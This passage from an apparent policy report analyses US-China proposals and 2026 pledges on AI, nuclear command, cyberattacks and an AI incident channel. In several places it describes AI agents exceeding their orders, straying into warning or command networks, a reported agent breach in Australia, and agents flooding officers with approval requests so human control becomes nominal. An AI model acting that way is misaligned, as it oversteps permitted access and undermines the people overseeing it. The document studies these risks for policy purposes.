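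| Jiang | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |

Sharikov's declaration would restrict governments the most, because those that kept it would give up network attacks on a rival's nuclear command by any method. But it would cover only intentions, which can change quickly. His model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and so accepted that each could destroy the other. That treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Satellites can photograph the large radars and launchers that missile defences need, but Sharikov considers verification provisions for AI "nearly impossible to agree on" between two countries.

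Kahl's pledge would be harder to interpret. Suppose American hackers use AI to find a flaw in Chinese software, and three months later an officer exploits it by hand to block a launch order. Washington could say that AI had only helped with research, and Beijing could reply that the attack would have been impossible without it. As AI writes more of the software used in attacks, a strict reading of the pledge would forbid nearly every attack, while a loose one would forbid very few.

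Kahl recognises a related difficulty: even within a rival's armed forces, outsiders can't easily tell which drones or satellites use AI at all.

Sisson's and Jiang's rules for nuclear command are the easiest for governments to accept, because they still allow attacks on a rival's command. An American president could order an AI-enabled attack on Chinese command, and Xi could order one on American command. Leaders also have their own reasons to control an operation that might start a nuclear war, just as they do to control their own nuclear weapons. So the rules are much closer to a promise about a state's own command than to a limit on attacking a rival's.

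Rules that require human authority for an attack address attacks that nobody ordered, such as a military AI agent straying into a warning network. But such rules don't physically stop an agent from exceeding its orders. Armed forces would also have to keep agents off certain networks, limit what they could do without approval, and test whether these controls worked.

Human approval can also provide very little control. An officer could approve an operation against 300 substations with a single signature, without knowing that one of them powered a command post. Or an AI agent could request approval for 200 steps an hour, leaving the officer 18 seconds for each. Jiang wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" is, so that they don't use the same term while allowing AI different amounts of freedom. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua warns, in his own response to Sisson, that people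 who nominally control military AI often have little real chance to intervene.

In Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Sun proposes extending human control beyond nuclear weapons to other "strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He would initially leave it to unofficial talks to define these systems. He also advises both countries to build on principles they already share before moving to detailed military talks. This approach is realistic about what Beijing would accept, but the extended principle would still govern who decides to attack, not whether an attack is allowed.

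Baptista and Chen reported that neither the US nor the Chinese government had publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals by mid-September. The official dialogue and incident channel that followed have no enforcement or verification (Lonergan 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*).

### What counts as nuclear command

A promise to leave nuclear command alone needs to say what nuclear command is. Levite and colleagues offer three ways to do it, in order of decreasing ambition:

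1. The two countries agree on a general description of the core. It could include command posts, warning satellites and radars, nuclear weapons and their delivery systems, the links between them, and essential support such as power supplies.
2. Each country chooses some parts of its own system and gives the other a list.
3. Neither country describes its system in advance. When one finds the other's intruder in a part it considers core, it says so and expects the intruder to leave immediately.

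A general description of nuclear command would protect the most, but China and the United States may not mean the same thing by the term. SIPRI reports that in China it refers mainly to the software and applications used in command systems, while the American definition includes much more infrastructure. A general description would also have to include or exempt entangled systems, which serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Uncertainty about whether those systems are covered also makes an unspoken limit on attacking nuclear command unclear.

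Power supplies widen the boundary further. A missile base may have its own generators and also draw on a civilian grid. If the promise covers the whole grid, China would have to give up access it might want in a war over Taiwan. If the promise covers only the generators, an attack on the grid could leave the base on backup power, and officers there might not know why.

A list is more precise, but each government would have reasons to write a misleading one. It could add conventional headquarters to protect them from attack. It could also omit its most secret bunker to avoid revealing the bunker's importance to its rival, and the promise would then not cover one of the places where an attack would do the most harm. Even an honest list might be wrong. Levite and colleagues observe that command systems mix old and new equipment and depend on outside networks in ways that even the few people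 with full clearance struggle to understand.

The study also considers a separate promise not to target satellites that are especially important for nuclear command. This might be easier to define, because both countries can track satellites and know roughly what many of them do. It would also cover some of the most dangerous entangled systems, which have both nuclear and conventional roles. Acton (2018) thinks cyber operations against entangled command systems might be especially risky, and finds that China seems particularly concerned about these operations. But an American commander who agreed to leave such a satellite alone would have to let it keep guiding conventional attacks on American ships.

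Jiang's categories of energy, finance and healthcare are easier to understand than the core of a command system, but they aren't equally easy to give up as targets. Hospitals have little military value, so an attacker would lose little by promising to spare them. Power companies are harder to spare because they supply military bases, ports and radar stations. Banks are somewhere in between. Disrupting them would not stop an aircraft from taking off, but it might frighten a government, and all three countries have an interest in a working international payment system. A promise that covered hospitals first would have the best chance, and investigators could examine the damage to a hospital network without revealing military secrets.

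### Promises that would also ban spying

All three countries have reasons to spy on each other's nuclear command systems. Lindsay notes that they can gather intelligence in peacetime and prepare to disable nuclear forces in war, although he stresses how hard it is to break in and take control undetected. The proposals by Sharikov, Kahl, Sisson and Jiang concern attacks or interference, so an intruder who only read messages would not violate them as worded.

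The joint study by Levite and colleagues proposes a stricter promise, under which intelligence agencies could still use satellites, intercepted radio signals and human spies but could not enter core command systems through computer networks. Any such intrusion would violate the promise whatever its purpose, and the victim wouldn't have to guess whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack.

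Chinese participants generally welcomed such promises, while most of the Americans thought them unwise or impractical. One possible reason is that the side with better access would give up more. The study also notes that early warning of an enemy's preparations is especially valuable and can strengthen deterrence if the enemy expects its preparations to be discovered. In a crisis, a Chinese agency that could read American messages might learn that the United States was not about to attack.

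A ban that spies mostly obeyed could also make the remaining intrusions more frightening and give leaders more reason to act on each one. Suppose that without a ban, a country would find 20 intrusions into its command networks over ten years, 18 by spies and two by people preparing an attack. Each intrusion it found would have a 10% chance of being attack preparation. If a ban prevented 15 of the intrusions by spies but neither of the other two, the country would find only five, and each would have a 40% chance of being attack preparation.

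Such a ban would therefore work best if it stopped preparations for attack as well as spying. A government that wants to be able to attack has no reason to give up that option just because it has stopped spying, and it might need the same access to do either.

As a weaker alternative, Levite and colleagues suggest that each country require its own senior leaders to approve any operation against the other's nuclear command. This would still permit spying and even attack, but someone who understood the danger would have to weigh the value of the information against the chance that the other side would find the intruder and misread the purpose. Levite and colleagues also warn that secrecy separates the people who run cyber operations from those who know how nuclear command works. Without such a rule, both groups might fail to notice that an operation threatened a launch network.

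### How a breach would come to light

If an attacker disrupted nuclear command, the victim would probably notice the failure, though perhaps not the cause. Violations of a rule against letting AI decide to attack would be much harder to detect. An attack started by an AI agent could use the same software, take the same route and cause the same damage as one ordered by a general. Only the attacker's own records would show whether a person or an AI made the decision.

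This could tempt governments to lie after an incident under Sisson's or Jiang's rule. A government whose AI agent had hit a forbidden target by accident would have to admit a violation to show that the attack wasn't deliberate. A government that had attacked on purpose could blame an agent, which would be less embarrassing. Either government might offer records to support its account, but its rival would have little reason to trust them, and genuine records could reveal how the attack tool worked.

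The third option in the study by Levite and colleagues is meant to build detection into the promise. It resembles the 1971 agreement, in which each superpower promised to report signs of interference with its warning systems. If China told the United States that it had found an American intruder in a core network, and the intruder left within a day, China would learn something useful about American intentions.

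But engineers who find an intruder often want to watch it quietly to learn what it is looking for. A complaint would end that chance and show the rival which of its methods the engineers can detect. A country could also declare an ordinary military network "core" to make a spy leave. And the promise would work only after someone found an intruder. If a foothold has a 10% chance of discovery each year, it will last about ten years on average before the victim can complain.

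A country could also accuse the wrong government of breaking its promise. Levite and colleagues cite Russian hackers who took over an Iranian group's tools and used them against organisations in at least 35 countries. The hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics planted false clues pointing to North Korea, and investigators later traced the attack to Russia. If Washington blamed Beijing for a Russian intrusion, China would appear to have broken its promise even if it truthfully denied responsibility.

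The study therefore suggests that each country take responsibility for groups that it directs or that use its territory or tools it developed, and for allies it has considerable influence over. American experts liked this idea, but Chinese experts doubted that it was feasible in the political climate at the time. The arrangement would at least stop a government from excusing an attack because a contractor had carried it out. The disagreement would probably be hard to settle, since China has publicly called Volt Typhoon a criminal gang with no state sponsor.

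Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more optimistic. It argues that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than agreements on either subject alone, and it has started a project to find measures that both Beijing and different American leaders might accept. It also argues that armed forces take years to absorb new technology, so an agreement could stay relevant for longer than the latest model, despite the common objection that AI changes too quickly for diplomacy. It adds that companies already publish some of their standards and testing practices, which an agreement could refer to without exposing secret programmes.

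These arguments are strongest for AI in a state's own nuclear command, where engineers change equipment slowly and test it for years. They are weaker for cyberattacks, because a military hacking unit can switch to a new model in days, and a published safety standard wouldn't show which targets the unit had given the model.

### Protecting command without a partner

A government can protect its own nuclear command without waiting for a rival to promise anything. In *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*, Perkovich and Levite (2021) argue that neither the United States nor China needs to wait for the other. This matters because the two governments disagree even about where to begin. Levite and colleagues found that Chinese officials want trust before concrete steps, while American officials think concrete steps build trust. Washington also wants Beijing to acknowledge that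 it has offensive cyber capabilities, and Beijing wants Washington to acknowledge that U.S. capabilities are superior and could threaten China's second strike.

The most direct step is to make command systems harder to enter and quicker to recover. Governments can isolate nuclear networks from the internet, check the suppliers of parts, and add backup power, command posts and communications channels. In the earlier example of a launch order with four independent routes, adding a fifth would halve the attacker's chance of blocking them all, from about 6% to 3%. A promise with a 50% chance of being kept would also halve the danger if the rival would otherwise certainly attack. The advantage of a new route is that its owner can test it at any time, rather than having to wait for a war to find out whether the promise holds.

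Better protection can still worry a rival, because a reliable command system helps a country coordinate a first strike as well as retaliate. Levite and colleagues report that China thinks American modernisation goes well beyond cyber security and improves the ability to strike first. One Chinese participant objected to measures meant to weaken the other side's nuclear forces, and favoured isolation, safer supply chains and backups. The study's participants thought the United States could regard some Chinese improvements, such as backup power and less dependence on digital equipment, as stabilising. They were more worried by steps that loosen control, such as delegating launch authority or launching on warning.

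Separating nuclear from conventional networks would deal with entanglement more directly. The United States has begun doing this in space. In July 2025 the US Space Force chose Boeing to build the first of a new group of satellites for nuclear communications. They will eventually take over that work from the Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which nuclear and conventional forces share. Elsewhere, however, the Pentagon plans to bring nuclear and conventional command closer together.

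Separate nuclear and conventional systems cost more, and a rival has to believe that they are separate. If Chinese commanders think a conventional satellite has a secret nuclear role, they gain no confidence that attacking it is safe. If they believe the systems are separate, they may attack the conventional satellite more readily, and they will also know which satellites to disable if they want to stop a nuclear order. A government might prefer to keep its systems mixed because the danger of nuclear escalation helps protect its conventional forces.

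Sun doubts that technical separation is practical for many systems, because the same missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both nuclear and conventional missions. In his response to Sisson, he recommends better ways to judge the other side's intentions during a crisis. He is probably right about bombers, which would be very expensive to duplicate. Software and communications are easier to divide, and even partial separation would mean that fewer conventional attacks could accidentally cut off a nuclear communications channel.

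Governments can also review their own systems for dangerous faults. The United States carried out such a "fail-safe" review of its nuclear forces, and SIPRI recommends that future reviews cover failures in AI models and threats to information security. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for such reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Each country could keep its findings secret, so the reviews would require far less openness than inspections.

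The last unilateral step is for a government to control its own attackers. Levite and colleagues recommend five kinds of oversight for cyber operations:

- **Policy:** how would foreign governments and the public react if they discovered the operation?
- **Technical:** will the tool do only what its makers intend, and could someone else capture and reuse it?
- **Operational:** does an authorised chain of command keep control throughout?
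- **Intelligence:** what sources and methods would discovery expose?
- **Legal:** do the tool and the operation comply with domestic and international law?

The 2017 WannaCry attack is a well-known illustration of the technical question. North Korean hackers used a tool that the US National Security Agency had developed and that had leaked earlier that year, and the attack disrupted hospitals in Britain. The makers of an AI agent also have to ask what it might do if it encounters a network they hadn't expected.

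This kind of oversight could prevent an operation against a port from spreading into a warning system. It slows a government down somewhat and requires more people to know about secret operations, but the government doesn't have to give up any target. A rival would gain some protection from accidents, even if it never learned that the rules existed, but no protection from a deliberate attack that had passed all five reviews.

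## Human-control pledges and AI incident channels

The United States and China have agreed that people should control certain military decisions and that each government should be able to contact the other about a serious AI incident. Neither commitment limits the AI that either country can aim at the other's nuclear command systems or critical infrastructure, which helps explain why both governments could accept them.

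### Who has promised human control

In a 2022 paper for a conference on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the pledge beyond the launch order to at least some of the warnings and advice that reach a leader.

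In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, invited China and Russia to make a similar statement. Analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group told GZERO Media that China appeared to share the principle, and that Russia's silence wouldn't necessarily mean it planned to hand such decisions to AI. Jeremy Chan thought Beijing might still hold back because Washington would not reduce its stockpile or promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Alex Brideau thought Moscow might save the statement for wider negotiations with Washington.

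China agreed six months later without getting either concession. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026).

The Lima wording is narrower than the allied pledge because it covers only the decision itself. Under it, AI could assess the warning, estimate the damage and rank the possible responses, as long as a person then made the choice.

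### The September 2026 dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials first met for government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed to hold such talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations that September, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side, said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers.

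Days later, at a summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reprints both governments' texts. The table compares them with the two countries' accounts of the Lima and Shenzhen meetings.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
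| Lima, November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No major military operation without a human, according to Bessent | AI should always remain under human control, according to Xi |

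Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, according to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text, however, calls it AI. This makes little practical difference, but it shows that the two governments could describe even a three-sentence agreement differently.

The United States and China may also want different things from the talks. According to Xinhua, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the dialogue three days after the summit as part of China's work on global AI governance, with the UN at its centre. Trump opposes global rules for AI. Bessent described a more limited aim, to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

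The September agreement left the most important details open. Chinese negotiators said that time had been short, according to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an outlet linked to China's state broadcaster. It listed several questions for November:

- What counts as a major risk, or as a serious loss of control over a model?
- Which incidents must a government report, and how quickly?
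- What information must it share?
- What happens if it doesn't report?

Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) adds that the two sides had not settled who would decide whether an incident was a serious threat to national security. China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

It is also unclear whether the channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it had started operating. But in mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still didn't specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

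### What happened in November

Bessent said in September the next talks would take place in Shenzhen and cover AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November he told an audience in New York that he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

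Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account mentions neither the dialogue nor the incident channel and includes no remarks by Trump about AI.

It is unclear whether officials held the promised dialogue as a separate session. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin (2026), still described the next round as due that month. Neither government is known to have published answers to the questions left open in September. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

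The most specific result comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

He gave two versions of the agreement in the same interview. One was that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include a drone's choice of route. The other was that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much smaller category.

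Bessent went to Shenzhen with Trump, which gives his account some credibility. But Xinhua reported only Xi's general remark about human control, which could refer to civilian AI as easily as to weapons. The leaders may have discussed military operations and Beijing chose not to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a broad principle into a more precise promise than Xi made. Until Beijing confirms that the pledge covers military operations, Washington would have trouble holding China to it.

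### Why these commitments were easier to reach

The commitments require little change from each government because they mostly match what it already does. Generals don't want a major operation to start without them. China's UN ambassador had already called for human control of weapon systems that use AI in March 2024, eight months before the Lima meeting.

They also leave each side's targets alone. The table applies the Lima wording and Bessent's narrower version to four possible actions.

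| Action | Lima understanding, 2024 | Bessent's account, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI launches a nuclear weapon by itself | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| AI starts a cyberattack on a power grid by itself | Not covered | Forbidden if the attack is "major" |
| An officer orders AI to disable a rival's warning network | Not covered | Allowed |
| AI keeps hidden access to a port for use in a war | Not covered | Probably allowed |

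Bessent's version would therefore only slightly restrict AI aimed at a rival. It would rule out large attacks that nobody had ordered, but it would not protect any target from an attack that a person had approved. The Brookings-Tsinghua proposals on human authority over cyberattacks have the same gap.

Neither country has had to slow its military use of AI. Early in 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a strategy to make American forces "AI-first" and speed up the use of AI in training, intelligence analysis and combat. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the understanding on human involvement. In the same interview he defended limits on chip sales to China and said American laboratories had to keep their lead.

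### A human decision based on an AI error

None of these pledges defines human control, so a president who approves a machine's advice in ten seconds and one who studies the evidence for an hour would both meet them.

A reported American mistake shows that a human-control pledge might change little. In September, CNN reported that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had used an AI chatbot in the spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. According to Huxiu's retelling, the chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was taking nuclear weapons components to Iran. American aircraft took off and special forces prepared to board the ship, until a senior analyst re-examined the report and found it was wrong. CNN relied on four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment.

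If this account is right, a human analyst used the chatbot and human commanders prepared the operation. The commanders could have boarded the ship on false intelligence and still kept a promise that no major operation would start without a person involved. According to CCTV News, officers discovered only during the final review that AI had helped to write the report. Shanahan described this danger, in which AI outside the formal command system shapes what leaders believe without their knowing it.

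CNN's report of the incident may have added urgency to the AI channel, but it probably wasn't the origin of the idea. Rudd said that the governments had agreed on the channel in principle in May. Huxiu suggests that the incident prompted the channel, since negotiators met two days after the report. The governments have not connected the two.

The value of human control depends on whether the person has evidence besides the machine's conclusion. Suppose that, during a crisis, leaders think there is a 1% chance of a nuclear attack on a given night. An AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks, but also reports an attack on 1% of nights without one. When it reports an attack, the chance that the attack is real is only 50%. If an independent radar system with the same accuracy also reports an attack, the chance rises to 99%.

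A president would satisfy the Lima understanding whether he or she ordered a launch on the AI report alone or waited for radar confirmation. Waiting makes a mistaken launch far less likely, but the president might have to decide before the radars could confirm anything. A pledge to obtain independent evidence before a launch would be more useful, but harder for governments to accept because they might fear losing their missiles while they waited.

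Outsiders can't verify even the simpler promise. Chinese officials could see an American missile launch and not know whether a person had considered the order, accepted a recommendation or never been consulted. This lack of verification matters less for the launch decision, which leaders want to keep for themselves anyway, but they have less reason to slow down a warning system or give a tired officer more time to question it.

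### A call about an AI agent in a command network

Human-control pledges say little about what to do when an AI agent has already gone somewhere it shouldn't. This is where an incident channel could help. Take the case of American engineers who find an AI agent, apparently Chinese, in a network that carries warning data to Strategic Command:

1. The engineers try to work out who sent the agent, what it has copied and whether it can damage anything. This could take hours or days.
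2. American officials decide whether to call Beijing. A call would end their chance to watch the agent in secret.
3. Beijing says that the agent strayed from another task, denies that it is Chinese, or asks for time. Its officials may not know the answer yet.
4. Beijing searches its own records and shuts the agent down, while American engineers check whether it has stopped and look for copies.
5. American leaders decide whether to close the matter, retaliate or put their nuclear forces on higher alert.

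A claim that the intrusion was an accident is weak evidence, because a government caught preparing an attack would probably make the same claim. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 70% chance that the intrusion was an accident. If China would describe every real accident as an accident, and 90% of deliberate intrusions as accidents too, the claim raises Washington's estimate only to 72%.

Washington can learn more from China's actions than from its words. Suppose China would shut down the agent and identify every copy within an hour in 80% of real accidents, but in only 20% of deliberate intrusions. If China did this, Washington's estimate of the probability that the intrusion was an accident would rise from 70% to 90%. That would still leave a 10% chance that China had been preparing an attack, and the agent might already have sent a map of the network back to China.

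A call is more convincing if it comes before the victim has found anything, because a government that planned to use a foothold in a war would be unlikely to disclose it. But the caller would have to admit that its agent was in a rival's command network, and its armed forces might also have to explain what the agent was meant to do there.

A government also can't warn a rival about an intrusion it hasn't noticed. OpenAI took about two months to discover its agent's breach in Australia, and another few weeks to report it. A rule requiring notice within 24 hours of discovery would shorten only the second delay. To shorten the first, governments would have to keep good records of what their agents did and check those records quickly.

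Bessent has described a channel for serious incidents involving each country's models. That description would fit a company's chatbot that escapes a test and attacks hospitals. A military agent inside a nuclear command network is a harder case, because reporting it might expose a secret operation. The report would also have to reach defence officials quickly, while the US Treasury has led the AI talks. Separately, the US and China agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Connecting the AI channel to that military communication system would probably matter more than the wording of the AI dialogue.

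### The balloon and the unanswered call

The Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023 is a test case for the channel because it involved nearly the same sequence of events. The American military detected the balloon near Alaska on 28 January, and the Pentagon announced its presence on 2 February. The next day China's foreign ministry expressed regret and said the balloon was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. On 4 February an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina.

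The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. Beijing had already suspended several military dialogues in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It did not agree to resume them until November 2023.

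The two governments already had a way to talk in 2023, so another telephone line wouldn't have solved the problem. Beijing refused the call because it was angry about what Washington had just done, and a dispute over an AI agent could easily lead to the same refusal. An agreed duty to answer might help a little, because officials could justify taking a call as a technical routine even while their leaders refused to speak to each other.

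The Chinese explanation may also have been partly true. General Mark Milley, the top American military officer at the time, later said the craft was a spy balloon that had gathered no intelligence, and that strong winds had pushed it off its route. An AI agent could raise the same problem if a spy agency sent it into one network and it entered another by mistake. The United States could be right that the agent was spying even if China was telling the truth when it said it hadn't meant to enter American nuclear command.

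American leaders had a week to decide what to do about a slow, visible object that posed no immediate threat. They could photograph it and later examine the wreckage. Leaders who found an AI agent in a warning network during a crisis might have only minutes to decide, and their engineers might not know what it could do.

The Moscow-Washington hotline, a text link that began operating in 1963, has worked under such pressure. In June 1967, after Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell the Soviet leadership that American aircraft were flying to the area only to investigate. Soviet forces in the Mediterranean could watch where the aircraft went. Nobody can watch an AI agent inside a command network in the same way, so the recipient of a message about one would have to rely more on the message itself.

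### What the incidents-at-sea agreement had

The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea is a more encouraging precedent. In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships often followed each other closely and pretended to attack. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days.

The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and stop pointing weapons at each other's ships to simulate an attack. The two navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and usually met every year to discuss them. Incidents became less common but didn't stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

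An AI channel would lack most of what made the naval agreement useful:

| | Incidents at sea | AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour | Specific rules for captains | None published |
| What each side can see | The other ship and its movements | Traces in a network, often after a delay |
| Who handles an incident | Naval officers | Not publicly known |
| Reason to cooperate | A collision endangers both crews | An intrusion mostly endangers the victim |
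| Regular review | Usually every year | A dialogue whose schedule is still uncertain |

The problem in the last row is the easiest to fix. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. Annual meetings between navies let officers discuss past incidents away from the ships involved and learn how the other navy worked. American and Chinese specialists could begin with less sensitive cases, such as a company's AI agent that entered a foreign business's network by mistake. They could agree in advance on which records to exchange, and hold exercises to measure how long replies take.

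Visibility and incentives are much harder to change. Governments could promise that every military AI agent would carry a hidden mark that its owner could later use to prove its origin. The mark would help after an accident, but once the owner had revealed the mark, the victim of a secret operation could also use it to prove who was responsible, so intelligence agencies would probably refuse to use it.

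### Confidence-building and its limits

Lonergan argues that the dialogue and channel should count as confidence-building measures, not arms control. They don't slow either country's AI development or change the balance of AI power between them. They are meant to make each side's actions clearer to the other and reduce the chance that an accident leads to a wider conflict. She thinks Cold War experience with such measures offers some guidance, although AI and the US-China relationship both create new difficulties.

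Her argument also explains how two governments can cooperate on AI while racing to lead in it. Both expect AI to improve their intelligence, targeting and command, but fear that it could cause a dangerous mistake. China warned in 2021 that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation". A communication channel addresses that fear without requiring either side to give up the advantages it hopes to gain.

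This is the right standard for the channel, which should be judged by whether anyone answered when an AI agent acted in ways its operators did not intend. China's continued access to American ports would not make the channel a failure. The human-control pledges fit Lonergan's category less neatly, because a promise that AI will never start a major attack restrains how a country uses a weapon, even if the country had no plans to use it that way.

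Governments can also rely too much on confidence-building measures. If American officials came to expect a call after every accident, they might treat an intrusion without one as deliberate, even though the Chinese military might simply not have noticed what its agent had done. A rival could also falsely claim an accident to gain a few hours during a deliberate attack. Abiri points out that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and he thinks the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

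Russia has not matched the human-control statements of the other four main nuclear powers, and it has no part in the American-Chinese dialogue or channel. The declaration Putin made with Trump and Xi in Shenzhen doesn't mention AI.

If American engineers found a Russian AI agent in a command network, Washington could use the old hotline or the nuclear risk reduction centres, but Moscow has not agreed on what to disclose about an AI incident or how fast to reply. If the engineers weren't sure whether the agent was Russian or Chinese, a call to Beijing might help rule China out, but Washington would have no comparable AI channel to Moscow.
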